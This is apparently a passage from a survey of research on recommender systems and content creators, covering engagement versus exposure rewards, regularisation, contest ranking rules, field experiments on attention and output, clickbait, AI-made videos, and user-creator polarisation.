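### Paying for exposure or for engagement

How much users lose through competition depends on whether creators are rewarded for being seen or for being enjoyed. Suppose a creator can make either an in-depth film or a bland clip. One viewer values the film at 1 and another values it at 0, while both value the clip at 0.01. Both value all other content at 0, and each sees only the best match.

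The film wins the first viewer but shares the second with everybody else's worthless content, while the clip wins both viewers. A creator rewarded for exposure therefore makes the clip, and welfare is 0.02 instead of 1. The price of anarchy is 50 here and can grow without limit, because the creator would still make the clip if it were worth even less. A creator rewarded for engagement, meaning the benefit that users get from the content, would earn 1 from the film and 0.02 from the clip, and so would make the film. Yao and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the loss under exposure can be arbitrarily large.

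In their main model, creators earn engagement. The platform shows each user the K best matches, and the user picks the item with the highest sum of match score and a random term. This term stands for anything the platform cannot predict, such as the user's mood, and it counts as part of the user's benefit. Its scale can again be called τ, because it leads to the same formula for the chance of choosing each item on the list. The price of anarchy is then always below

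1 + 1/c

where c depends on K and τ. It equals 1 if the list has only one item or if choices are fully predictable, and it grows with both list length and randomness. Competition therefore never costs users more than half of the possible welfare. For long lists, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + O(1/log K), which means that the part above 1 shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the logarithm of K.

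The limit falls slowly as the list gets longer. With τ at 0.1, it is 1.84 for a list of five items, and the formula gives 1.54 for a list of a hundred. With τ at 0.5, the figures are 1.52 and 1.19.

For the core of the proof, let W be the welfare at an equilibrium and W* the best possible welfare. Suppose each creator in turn switches to what they would make in the arrangement that achieves W*, while the others keep their equilibrium choices.

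1. An item adds more to welfare when there is less other content. The amounts that the switched items would add, each on its own, therefore come to at least W* − W.
2. A creator who earns engagement gets at least c times what the item adds to welfare. Together, the creators would earn at least c(W* − W) from their switches.
3. At an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching, so the creators' present rewards are at least as high as this. These rewards add up to W, because they are the users' benefits.

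Hence W ≥ c(W* − W), so W*/W ≤ 1 + 1/c. The argument fails when providers are rewarded for exposure, because the rewards then add up to the number of views, which may be high even if users get very little from them.

The proof assumes only that each creator does at least as well, on average, as they would have done by always making the best single type of content. Many methods of learning by trial and error achieve this in the long run, even if creators never settle on what to make. The limit then applies to average welfare over time.

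The result also helps explain why earlier models were more pessimistic. With one recommendation or fully predictable choices, c is 1 and the limit is 2. The sports example approaches this limit as the number of small groups grows. Yao and colleagues report that a 2019 model by Ben-Porat and others, in which creators choose positions on a line, also gave a limit of 2. The unlimited losses in the 2018 model arose where creators earned exposure.

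The loss stays below half because creators are assumed to be rewarded for engagement. The bound improves for long lists largely because the random term is counted as a benefit. A user who picks from K worthless items still gets τ log K on average, just from having a choice, and no list can be worth more than 1 + τ log K. The price of anarchy therefore cannot exceed 1 + 1/(τ log K), however creators are rewarded and even if all their content is worthless. For a hundred items and τ = 0.5, this gives 1.43, compared with 1.19 from the theorem. The theorem's bound is tighter, but both approach 1 at the same rate as K grows. A price of anarchy close to 1 for very long lists is therefore weak evidence that creators are making what users want.

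In simulations by Yao and colleagues, rewarding creators for engagement gave better results than rewarding them for exposure, but the advantage narrowed as recommendation lists became longer and users' choices more random. When exposure was rewarded, with two recommendations, little randomness and more than ten creators, the best possible welfare could be more than twice the actual welfare. In a test with MovieLens data and engagement as the reward, welfare was only about 10% below the best possible with five simulated creators who learned at a suitable rate, and about 2% below with a hundred. The creators still made more dramas, the most popular genre, than would have been best for users.

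Yao and colleagues see this as a defence of the myopic policy. They prove that any other policy with K recommendations can beat it by at most a small fraction of the best possible welfare, and that this fraction is again roughly proportional to 1/log K. Mladenov and colleagues' finding that the myopic policy can drive valuable providers away is compatible with this result, because creators in the competition model have no costs and never leave. Someone with an audience of ten can therefore serve travel fans indefinitely.

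The theorem also assumes that engagement measures what users gain. If people watch out of unwanted habit, paying creators for watch time rewards them for feeding that habit. According to *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, a 2024 study by Immorlica and colleagues found that ranking by engagement can reduce user welfare when creators can raise engagement with clickbait. Yao and colleagues leave open what happens when creators' rewards are only loosely related to users' benefit. They note that platforms reward both engagement and exposure, with engagement rewards more common for established creators and exposure rewards more common for new ones.

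### When creators follow the platform's estimates

So far, the platform has known users' tastes exactly. In reality it has to estimate them from noisy data, and creators who want recommendations will aim at the estimates. In November 2025, Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, examined how this changes the best amount of regularisation, a standard way to keep a model from fitting noise. The platform chooses the user's embedding u to minimise

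Σⱼ (Rⱼ − u · vⱼ)² + λ‖u‖²

where Rⱼ is the user's recorded response to item j and vⱼ is the item's embedding. The second term penalises long embeddings. A higher λ makes the estimate less sensitive to noise, but it also introduces a bias, because tastes supported by little data shrink the most.

Suppose a user's true tastes are 0.8 for mainstream content and 0.6 for niche content, and the platform has nine mainstream items and one niche item. Leaving noise aside, the estimate is (0.8, 0.6) when λ is 0, (0.72, 0.30) when it is 1 and (0.38, 0.05) when it is 10. If the items are fixed, this bias is harmless because the platform only needs to recognise that the user prefers mainstream content. The user gets a match of 0.8 in each case. Strong regularisation even helps, because it keeps noise from reversing the order of the two estimates.

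When creators compete, an error in the platform's estimate of what the user wants affects what they make, even though it had no effect on the choice between existing items. Wang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium, at least as many creators as there are places in the list make exactly what the platform estimates the user wants. In the example, the user's match with this content is 1 when λ is 0, 0.97 when λ is 1 and 0.88 when λ is 10.

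The best λ is therefore lower with competition, at least for users who prefer mainstream content and when there are many items. For users who prefer niche content, it is low with or without competition, since strong regularisation can hide their preference. In simulations with 400 mainstream-leaning users and ten creators, any λ of 10 or more was best when content was fixed, but with competition the best value was between 0 and 1, depending on how the platform rewarded creators. Wang and colleagues also found that the best λ was lower with competition in tests based on MovieLens and Amazon data.

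The size of this shift probably depends on how closely creators can match their items to users' estimated embeddings. A creator who sees only view counts cannot match an estimated embedding exactly, and a typical item has to serve many users whose estimated embeddings differ.

### Which ranking rule rewards quality

Platforms also influence how much effort creators put into an item. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, from April 2026, models this as a contest between n identical creators. Each chooses a quality q at a cost of q^β, and all users agree on which items are better. The platform shows the best item with probability p₁, the second best with probability p₂, and so on. A creator earns 1 when the platform shows their item.

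The best rule depends on the goal. The following values come from applying the paper's formulas to three creators with β at 2.

| Ranking rule | Expected quality of the item shown | Average quality of all items |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (1, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Equal shares for all but the last (½, ½, 0) | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Under both rules, creators compete until their expected costs equal their expected rewards, so their total expected cost is 1. The rule only affects how this total is distributed. Winner-takes-all leads to a few excellent items and more poor ones, and users see only the best, while equal shares lead to more even effort. When β is above 1, moderate effort by several creators produces higher average quality than great effort by one at the same total cost.

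The paper proves that winner-takes-all is best for the quality users see, whatever the value of β. Average quality across the platform is highest under equal shares for all but last place if β is above 1, and under winner-takes-all if β is below 1. If β is exactly 1, any rule that gives nothing to last place does equally well. A platform that cares about both goals should give the largest share to first place, equal shares to the middle places and nothing to last place. The choice matters more when there are many creators. With 101 creators and β at 2, average quality is about five times as high under equal shares as under winner-takes-all.

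These results assume a single scale of quality, so they cannot show whether anyone will serve the travel fans. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* allows for different categories and creators of different ability, on a platform funded by advertising. In this model, the best algorithm for the platform recommends some content that viewers would be better off not seeing, because exposure motivates creators to produce. Exposure drops sharply below a certain level of ability, while the most able creators also reach audiences outside their own category.

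### Whether real creators behave this way

Several cases suggest that creators adapt to recommendation policies. Hron and colleagues report that after Facebook changed its main feed in 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, warned that the update was boosting junk and divisive content. In Poland, the same update was followed by more negative political messages. An industry helps websites adapt to changes in Google's search ranking. Jagadeesan and colleagues mention musicians who changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment rules, and film-makers who produced low-budget films for specific audiences.

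These cases support the premise that creators make what the ranking rewards. They are much weaker evidence for the equilibria, because they do not show where creators would have ended up under a different policy. The Polish parties, for instance, might have become more negative anyway. The LinkedIn experiment had a control group, but it measured whether people kept posting, not whether they changed what they posted about. The tests on MovieLens, Last.fm and Amazon use real data only for users' tastes, and the models simulate the creators' moves.

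The models also differ in how much control creators are assumed to have over their items' embeddings. Hron and colleagues consider full control their least realistic assumption, since creators can change a video but rarely know how the change will move it in the embedding space. They argue that successful creators can get fairly close through trial and error, using detailed audience statistics, and by copying others. The price-of-anarchy result for engagement requires only that creators learn from their own results. The result on regularisation depends more on creators being able to place items precisely in the embedding space.

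A platform could test the assumption about rewards directly by paying some randomly chosen creators for views and others for a measure of how much users valued the content. If the models are right, the creators paid for views should drift towards bland content with broad appeal. But the two groups would still compete for the same users, so a change in what one group makes could alter which content earns the most for the other.

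## How much providers make, and how good it is

Creators who have chosen a topic still decide how many items to make and how much work to put into each. The recommendation policy affects both decisions because it determines how many people will see each item.

### Whether attention causes production

Creators who get more attention tend to post more, but posting more also brings attention. To isolate the effect of attention on posting, three platforms gave extra attention to randomly chosen creators.

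Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, analyse an experiment on small creators on an Asian short-video platform from 18 March to 1 April 2022. Small creators, defined as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, make up about 99% of creators there. The platform raised the ranking of videos from 480,048 small creators and left the ranking unchanged for a similar number. The first group received 265.65% more exposure and uploaded 5.87% more videos.

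*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) describes an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. For about two weeks, Twitter took a third of these users and multiplied their tweets' ranking scores by 16. They received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 in the control group. In the two weeks after the boost, they wrote 1.7% more tweets.

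*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Facebook showed the posts of a random 2% of producers to more of their followers. Likes rose by 26%, comments by 9% and posting by 0.19%.

An elasticity, here the percentage rise in output for each 1% rise in attention, puts these results on one scale. Because some of the changes are very large, it is best to calculate it from logarithms:

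elasticity = ln(output with boost / output without) / ln(attention with boost / attention without)

| Experiment | Rise in attention | Rise in output | Elasticity | Extra output if attention doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 266% (exposure) | 5.87% | 0.044 | 3.1% |
| Mummalaneni and colleagues | 170% (likes, retweets and replies) | 1.7% | 0.017 | 1.2% |
| Lada and colleagues | 26% (likes) | 0.19% | 0.008 | 0.6% |

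Dividing one percentage by the other gives 0.022, 0.010 and 0.007. By either calculation, attention has a small effect on output, at least within a few weeks.

Some of the variation between the experiments may be chance. The published standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 3.5% to 8.3% for the rise in uploads on the short-video platform and 0.2% to 3.2% for the rise in tweets. Lada and colleagues give no range for the 0.19%. The experiments also measured different things. One counted how often people saw the videos, and the others counted reactions. The short-video figure covers the period of the boost, while the Twitter figure covers the period after the extra attention had stopped.

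The Twitter result is especially hard to interpret because it is an average. The median user received eight reactions in both groups, so the 170% rise comes from a minority who gained a lot. People whose likes did not change had no new reason to tweet, so the elasticity may understate how strongly a typical user would respond to twice as many likes.

Mummalaneni and colleagues also estimated the response separately for different kinds of users. A standard estimate, which gives the most weight to users whose engagement rose most, was 0.0015 more tweets per extra reaction. The average of the individual estimates was 0.042, 28 times as high, probably because people who already get thousands of likes care little about one more. But the median estimate was only 0.009, and most users barely responded.

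Small creators might respond more because they start with so little attention. The diminishing returns to feedback in LinkedIn's data fit this explanation. Hu and colleagues report a stronger effect among the more popular of their small creators, which seems to conflict with it, but the effect is stronger only in the number of videos added. These creators already uploaded far more than the rest, so their output rose by a smaller percentage, just over 3% compared with about 6% for the others, on a rough calculation from the published estimates.

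A platform cannot use these elasticities to predict what would happen if it boosted everyone. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that multiplying all scores by 16 would not change the ranking. The extra attention one creator gets comes mostly from other creators, who may then produce less.

### Seeing fewer stars

Many creators are also viewers, and what they watch may affect how much content they make. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, using a large video platform for eight days in January 2021. The platform removed videos by a random 15% of its most popular creators from the feeds of a tenth of its users. Another tenth kept their normal feeds.

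The analysis covered about 100,000 people from these two groups who had both watched and uploaded videos in the previous month. Among those with the altered feeds, the typical follower count of the creators they watched fell by 25.64%. They spent 1.34% less time watching but uploaded 2.71% more videos. Their own follower counts and the reactions to their videos did not change detectably, so extra attention cannot explain the rise in uploads.

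Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations that they cannot separate. People who watched less had more time to make videos, and people who saw fewer stars may have felt they had a better chance of success. The time saved could be enough to make the extra videos. Someone who normally watches for an hour a day would save about 48 seconds a day, or 5.6 minutes a week. If they upload two videos a week, a 2.71% rise is about one extra video every 18 weeks. Over those weeks they would save more than an hour and a half.

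Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Foerderer and others in which a star's departure reduced similar creators' contributions by 16.7% to 20.4%, mainly because those creators made less rather than quit. In the January 2021 experiment, the stars were still there for most users and the smaller creators kept their audiences, so the result does not mean that a platform would get more content if its stars left.

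### What the extra content is worth

More uploads help users only if users want to watch them. In December 2022, the platform in the small-creator experiment removed a random half of small creators' videos from the pool available to 4.5 million viewers and left the pool unchanged for 9.1 million others. Hu and colleagues found that viewers with the smaller pool watched for 0.33% longer. This is consistent with the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, in which watch time fell when they removed popular creators.

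The average change in watch time combines a rise of roughly 0.4% among less active viewers with a fall of roughly 0.1% among the most active, who are a few per cent of viewers but account for 42% of all watch time. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but the published standard errors suggest that the fall among the most active viewers is not significant on its own.

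Small creators' videos seem to be less engaging but more varied. Viewers watched at least 90% of the video in 15.70% of views for small creators, compared with 36.02% for others. Hu and colleagues also found that a small creator's videos were spread over more topics than a larger creator's. This does not show whether small creators together cover topics that larger ones neglect, so it is limited evidence of variety.

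An 11-day experiment is also too short to measure the main benefit of supporting small creators, which is that some of them will later become popular. During the March 2022 boost, the treated creators gained almost four times as many new followers as the control group. Their exposure rose by a similar factor, so the extra viewers were about as likely to follow them as their usual viewers were.

### How strict relevance can reduce output

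Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, argue that better matching can itself discourage production. In their model, creators keep to one kind of content and choose only how much of it to make. If creator i makes xᵢ videos, and wᵢⱼ is the match between this creator and user j, the creator's share of the user's attention is

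xᵢ exp(wᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ xₖ exp(wₖⱼ/τ)

A higher τ spreads attention more evenly, as in the exposure model of Hron and colleagues. Each user has a fixed amount of attention, and each creator weighs the attention they receive against the cost of making videos. If the cost of an extra video never falls as output rises, the model has exactly one equilibrium.

Suppose there are two creators, and each has one fan who values that creator's videos at 1 and the other's at 0. A video costs 0.05, and each fan's attention is worth 1 in total. Let s be the share that goes to the fan's favourite when both creators make the same number of videos. When each makes x videos, a little more output raises a creator's attention from each fan at a rate of s(1 − s)/x per video. At equilibrium, the combined gain from both fans equals the cost, which gives

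x = 2s(1 − s) / 0.05

| Share going to the favourite | Videos per creator | Average match for users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no attention to relevance) | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.99 |

Output falls under stricter matching because creators compete less with each other and so have less reason to make more videos. Each creator receives the same total attention in every row. With loose matching, an extra video takes attention from the rival. With strict matching, the creator's fan hardly watches anyone else, so an extra video mostly takes attention from the creator's other videos.

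Yao and colleagues treat the average match as short-term satisfaction and assume that the number of videos measures the platform's long-term health. Doubling every creator's output does not change satisfaction in their formula, so the model does not show that users benefit from a larger pool. They combine the two goals by adding the number of videos, multiplied by a weight, to satisfaction. The platform has to choose this weight, which determines how much relevance it should give up for more videos.

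The size of the trade-off depends on how quickly costs rise with output. In the example, the tenth video costs no more than the first, and output falls by 64% when the favourite's share rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If total cost is instead proportional to xᵏ, the elasticity of output with respect to exposure is 1/k for a small creator whose attention is proportional to the number of videos. The small-creator experiment's estimate of 0.044 would then imply that k is about 23. With costs that steep, the same change in matching would reduce output by only about 4%.

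This calculation uses a two-week response to estimate the effect of a permanent policy, and people may adjust more when they have time to take up or abandon a hobby. It still suggests that the effect is modest in the short run. Yao and colleagues say that Instagram creators also post more when they receive more traffic, but a confidentiality agreement prevents the researchers from giving details.

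### When to spend viewers' attention on creators

A platform can direct attention to the producers who respond most, instead of loosening the matching for everyone. Lada and colleagues illustrate this with two viewers, two producers and two periods. Suppose a post by the first producer is worth 0.8 to each viewer and a post by the second is worth 0.5. Each viewer sees one post per period, and second-period benefits count for 90% as much as first-period benefits.

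The first producer will not post again, but the second will if at least one viewer reacts. The myopic policy shows both viewers the first producer's post, for a total of 1.6, and has nothing to show them in the second period. If one viewer sees the second producer's post instead, the total is 0.8 + 0.5 in the first period and 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5) in the second, or 2.2. Even the viewer who first sees the worse post is better off overall, with 0.95 instead of 0.8.

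To find such producers, Facebook trained one model to predict output with the boost and another to predict it without. A third model learned to predict the difference from a producer's characteristics. When the team divided producers by one of the most important characteristics, the boost raised posting by 1.5% (±1.1 percentage points) in one group and by 0.11% (±0.17) in the other. Facebook has used such models to rank its feed. But this approach gives no help to producers who post regardless of feedback, and it would give those who understood the rule a reason to post only when praised.

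*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* applies similar reasoning to quality. A creator's quality is their ability multiplied by their effort, and effort grows with the audience. A viewer's benefit is the quality multiplied by how much they value it, minus the burden of paying attention. Recommending a creator to a viewer who won't enjoy the content is therefore worthwhile if the extra effort it inspires benefits other viewers more than that viewer loses.

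For example, suppose eight keen viewers value quality at 2 and two lukewarm viewers value it at 0.5. Giving attention lowers a viewer's utility by 1, and a creator's effort is a tenth of the number of viewers. The table shows the outcome for creators at two levels of ability.

| Ability | Audience | Quality | Gain per keen viewer | Gain per lukewarm viewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 keen | 0.8 | 0.6 | – | 4.8 |
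| 1 | 8 keen, 2 lukewarm | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 8 keen | 0.4 | −0.2 | – | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 8 keen, 2 lukewarm | 0.5 | 0 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

The more able creator should get all ten viewers, even though two of them end up worse off, and the less able creator should get none. In this example, the best audience size jumps from zero to ten at an ability of about 0.59, because a creator just below that level would need a larger audience to make anything worth watching. The paper calls this jump an attention cliff.

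The higher total does not necessarily go to viewers. The advertisements that fund the platform also take up viewers' attention. If the platform knew exactly how much everyone valued quality, it would add advertisements until using the platform was barely worthwhile. In practice, it does not know this, so viewers keep some of the gain.

In this theory, the platform concentrates attention on able creators to get better content, whereas Yao and colleagues would spread it to get more content. The small-creator experiment offers little support for an effect on quality, since the extra exposure did not make videos longer or clearly change likes and comments per view. But the platform boosted those creators whatever they made, while in the theory creators receive the exposure only if they deliver the required quality. A proper test would have to make the boost conditional on quality too.

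A platform can also reward creators with money. Under a mild condition in the model, less able creators should receive only exposure. Above a certain ability, exposure should stay fixed and any further reward should be money, because showing a video to more uninterested people is a wasteful way to motivate its maker. When advertising earns more per view, viewers' attention becomes too valuable to use on poor matches, so the platform pays creators more and its recommendations become more relevant.

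Exposure matters to creators even where the platform pays them, because they can also earn money from sponsors, who generally pay for an audience. The paper quotes a forecast by the research firm EMARKETER that US social media creators will get 59% of their revenue from sponsored content in 2026 and 24.4% from platform payments.

### When clickbait works as well as effort

*Digital Content Creation* (Qian and Jain, 2024) studies how recommendations affect the effort of creators who receive a share of advertising revenue. According to a summary by Hu and colleagues, a platform can gain by favouring high-quality content even when it suits some users less well, because this makes creators compete on quality. But platforms have to recognise quality to reward it, and they usually infer it from clicks, watch time and reactions. Creators can raise all of these with clickbait, such as a misleading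 title or a pointless delay before the answer.

An invented example shows how this affects their choices. A creator has one unit of work for a video. Each unit of quality takes 1 unit of work, and each unit of clickbait takes 0.25. Engagement is quality plus clickbait, while the viewer's benefit is quality minus clickbait. Viewers leave at once if their benefit would be negative, so clickbait cannot exceed quality.

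If the platform ranks by quality, the creator puts everything into quality and the viewer's benefit is 1. If it ranks by engagement, the creator chooses 0.8 of each. Engagement then rises from 1 to 1.6. Quality falls only from 1 to 0.8, but the viewer's benefit falls from 1 to 0.

Clickbait in this example depends on quality, because viewers tolerate tricks only in videos that are otherwise worth watching. A weak crackdown is therefore counterproductive. If the platform makes clickbait harder, so that a unit costs 0.6, the creator chooses 0.625 units each of quality and clickbait. Quality falls, and viewers still gain nothing. The creator gives up clickbait and returns to a quality of 1 only when clickbait costs more than quality.

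In a 2024 study of competing creators, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier found that quality and clickbait rise together at equilibrium, and that making clickbait more costly can lower the average quality of what users consume. They also showed that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending content at random.

This limits what field experiments can establish about quality. Hu and colleagues report that quality did not suffer, but they measure it mainly by likes, comments and shares per view. These would also stay the same if creators put less work into their videos and more into attracting reactions. Treated creators commented more on their own videos and replied more to comments, which could be friendliness towards a new audience or an attempt to raise engagement. Asking viewers afterwards whether a video was worth their time would help distinguish effort from clickbait.

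### When production is nearly free

Generative AI reduces the cost of making a video, sometimes to almost nothing. In the example with two creators where recommendations don't depend on relevance, suppose the cost per video falls from 0.05 to 0.005 for both. Each creator then makes 100 videos instead of 10. They still divide the same amount of user attention and spend the same total, and users are no better matched to the videos they see.

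If only one creator has the cheaper AI method, that creator makes 33 videos and gets 91% of all attention, while the other cuts back from 10 videos to 3.3. Stricter matching reduces this advantage. At the level that earlier gave each favourite a share of 0.9, the creator without AI keeps 24% of attention instead of 9%, although the other still makes ten times as many videos.

In *Scale over Preference*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese video platform with over 400 million daily users. The platform introduced its own AI tool in its Local Life channel in early 2024. From June 2024 to May 2025, about 35% of the channel's active creators used the tool, and AI-made videos made up about 30% of uploads.

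The researchers matched 2,497 creators who first used AI in the second half of March 2025 with similar creators who did not use it. In April and May, the AI users typically uploaded about four more videos, and most of the extra videos were AI-made. Yet the two groups received about the same total number of completed views and of views long enough for the platform to count.

Viewers were less interested in each AI-made video. In 47,288 matched pairs of viewings, they were 7.6 percentage points less likely to watch an AI-made video for the minimum time and 2.7 points less likely to finish it. Over 31 days, the recommender also typically showed an AI-made video 59 fewer times than a comparable human-made one, and the AI-made video reached 90% of its exposure two days sooner.

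As the supply of AI-made videos grew, each new one got less exposure. Shi and colleagues interpret this as the recommender limiting the exposure of content that viewers like less. They found no such pattern for human-made videos, and average interest in videos across the channel remained stable.

Dilution alone could produce much of this decline in exposure. If AI-made videos as a group keep a fixed share of viewers' attention, doubling their number halves the average exposure per video, even if the recommender treats them as before. The finding rests on a Granger causality test, which shows only that past supply helps to predict later exposure. The platform would have to vary the supply or the ranking rule at random to find out whether the recommender was responding to viewers' preferences.

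The comparison of creators has a similar weakness, because people who took up the AI tool may already have been planning to post more, and matching on earlier behaviour cannot rule this out. AI may also have affected the other creators even though total engagement was similar, since both groups were competing for the same viewers. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) cites separate 2026 work in which the loss of viewers' attention was particularly large for creators who did not adopt AI.

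The data also come from one channel and stop in May 2025, so they don't cover how viewers respond to newer tools. The study counts a video as AI-made only if its creator used the platform's own tool. Detection software suggested that most of the remaining videos were human-made, but some may have been AI-made. Four of the ten authors work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, which has an interest in showing that recommenders can handle AI-made content.

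### Paying creators for what AI does not supply

If AI-made videos become hard to identify, a platform cannot pay people just for making videos themselves. Chaimanowong proposes paying for types of content that are in short supply, whether people or AI made them. In the model, creators can make content of their own type at a cost, use AI for free, or make nothing. The AI produces an item of a random type, with some types much more likely than others. Without intervention, most creators use AI, which leads to too much content of some types and too little of others.

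Suppose 90% of the AI's output is mainstream and 10% is niche, and the platform offers a bonus of 1 for each niche item. A niche creator earns the full bonus for each item made by hand, but only 0.1 on average for each item made with AI. The bonus makes manual work more attractive by 0.9, and to pay it the platform needs to know only what an item is about. Chaimanowong concludes that a well-chosen scheme can increase user engagement and the platform's profit, because users respond to the better supply.

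The scheme works because AI users in the model cannot choose what the AI produces. Chaimanowong defends this assumption by arguing that directing the AI takes effort, but it may not take much. If AI users can get a niche video just by asking for one, they also earn the full bonus, and the platform ends up paying them to flood the niche topics as well.

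## When users and creators adapt at the same time

While creators adjust their work to suit an audience, that audience's tastes may be moving towards what the creators already make. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) model both changes together in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*. They prove that, under certain conditions, all users and creators end up in at most two groups, however varied they were at the start. They also find that some common ways of making recommendations more diverse make this happen sooner.

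### One round of the model

Vectors of length 1 describe users' tastes and creators' content. In every round, the platform shows each user one creator. The chance that user u sees creator vᵢ follows the exposure formula of Hron and colleagues, with β in place of 1/τ:

exp(β u · vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(β u · vₖ)

A higher β means closer matching, and with β at 0 every creator is equally likely. Both sides then move:

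- new u ∝ u + ηᵤ f v
- new v ∝ v + η_c × (average of g u over the users who saw v)

The rates ηᵤ and η_c set how fast users and creators change, and ∝ again stands for rescaling to length 1. The impact functions f and g are positive when the user likes the content and negative when they dislike it. If f equals the match, the first line is Dean and Morgenstern's rule. For g, Lin and colleagues use the sign of the match, which is 1 for liked content and −1 for disliked content.

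The second line takes an average, so a creator with three viewers moves as far as one with three million. These creators want the people they reach to like them, but unlike creators in the exposure games, they don't seek a larger audience.

Suppose a user is at (1, 0) and a creator is at (0.6, 0.8), so their match is 0.60. Let f be the match, with ηᵤ = 0.2 and η_c = 0.1.

1. The user moves to (1, 0) + 0.2 × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.072, 0.096), which rescales to (0.996, 0.089).
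2. The creator moves to (0.6, 0.8) + 0.1 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0.8), which rescales to (0.659, 0.753).
3. Their match is now 0.996 × 0.659 + 0.089 × 0.753, or about 0.72.

If only the user had moved, the match would have been 0.67, and if only the creator had moved, 0.66.

If the creator instead starts at (−0.6, 0.8), the match is −0.60. The user and creator move away from each other, the user to (0.996, −0.089) and the creator to (−0.659, 0.753), and the match falls to −0.72. If the platform keeps pairing them, they end up at opposite points, whereas the first pair would have ended up at the same point.

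### Why at most two groups remain

The theorem has three conditions:

- Every creator always has at least some fixed, positive probability of reaching every user.
- Whenever the match is not exactly zero, seeing the content has at least a minimum effect L on the user, however weak the match.
- The rate ηᵤ is below 1/2, and η_c is at most ηᵤL/2.

From almost any starting point, and in any number of dimensions, the system then brings everyone arbitrarily close to a single point or to one of two opposite points. The worked example does not meet the second condition, because a match near zero has almost no effect. If f were the sign of the match, L would be 1 and the example's rates would only just qualify.

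The proof shows that once all users and creators are in two groups near opposite points, nobody ever leaves their group. A user who sees a creator from the same group moves towards that creator. A user who sees one from the opposite group moves away, which also leads towards the user's own group. Creators behave in the same way.

Lin and colleagues next show that some finite sequence of recommendations leads into the trap from almost any state. With a single creator, the platform can show this creator to everyone until all users have gathered around the creator's position or its opposite. To bring in a second creator, the platform repeatedly shows the new creator to one of the gathered users, which draws the new creator part of the way. It then brings that user back to the group and repeats the process. The platform adds the remaining creators one by one.

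No platform would plan such a sequence, but it can happen by chance because each recommendation in it has a positive probability. If it doesn't happen at first, it can still happen later, and it will eventually happen with probability 1. Similarly, someone who rolls a die forever will eventually roll a hundred sixes in a row.

### Short lists and random exposure

Many platforms consider only the k best matches for each user. This breaks the first condition, because creators outside that list have no chance of reaching the user. Suppose 50 creators form five tight groups of ten, each with its own users, and k is 10. Every user's ten best matches are then in the user's own group, so users see nothing from other groups and all five groups persist. In general, n creators can remain in n/k groups, rounded down.

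Adding a little random traffic guarantees the condition under which variety disappears, because it gives every creator a chance of reaching every user. A bonus for items unlike those a user has recently seen doesn't prevent the loss of variety as long as every creator keeps some chance of being shown.

The result about short lists proves that separate groups can last, but not that they will form. Lin and colleagues therefore ran 100 simulations of 50 creators and 100 users with random starting positions in ten dimensions. Each simulation lasted 1,000 rounds, with both rates set to 0.1. They measured polarisation by the average absolute value of the match between creators. This is 1 when all creators are at one point or two opposite points, and about 0.27 when 50 creators have random positions in ten dimensions.

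With β at 1 and no limit on the list, the score reached 1.00. It was 0.91 when each user could see only the 25 best matches, 0.50 with 10 and 0.27 with 1. Raising β to 3 without limiting the list also gave 0.91. Closer matching thus slowed the collapse, though the theorem implies that it can't prevent collapse.

For a second test, the team trained a two-tower model on MovieLens ratings and used its 16-dimensional embeddings as starting positions for 2,000 users and 2,000 creators. The platform in this simulation had to keep re-estimating the embeddings as they changed. These are the results with β at 1:

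| Creators a user can see | Average distance between creators | Diversity of a user's recommendations | Polarisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 1.14 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Users' recommendations are most diverse in the first row, where the system has collapsed completely. If the creators form two equal and opposite groups, then under the probability formula a user sees the closer group 88% of the time and the opposite group 12% of the time. The diversity measure is the variance of what the user sees, which is 4 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.42, and all of it comes from content the user strongly dislikes.

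The average distance between creators is misleading too. With two equal groups, about half of all pairs are at distance 0 and half at distance 2, so the average is 1.00. This looks better than the 0.61 in the second row, but the polarisation score is worse. When Lin and colleagues rewarded diverse recommendations more strongly on MovieLens, both the average distance and the polarisation score rose.

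A drawback of short lists is that, with 500 creators or fewer to choose from, everything a user sees is practically the same. The platform as a whole stays varied only because different users are confined to different niches. This outcome may appeal to someone who worries about two hostile camps, but not to someone who worries about filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already like.

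### How long the collapse would take

The theorem doesn't cover speed, and Lin and colleagues leave this question open. The probabilities guaranteed by the proof are too small to give a useful estimate of it. In the simulation with 50 creators and 100 users, the lowest possible chance of showing a particular creator to a particular user is about 0.0027. A planned round needs the right creator for all 100 users at once, which has a guaranteed probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵⁷, and the full sequence takes many such rounds.

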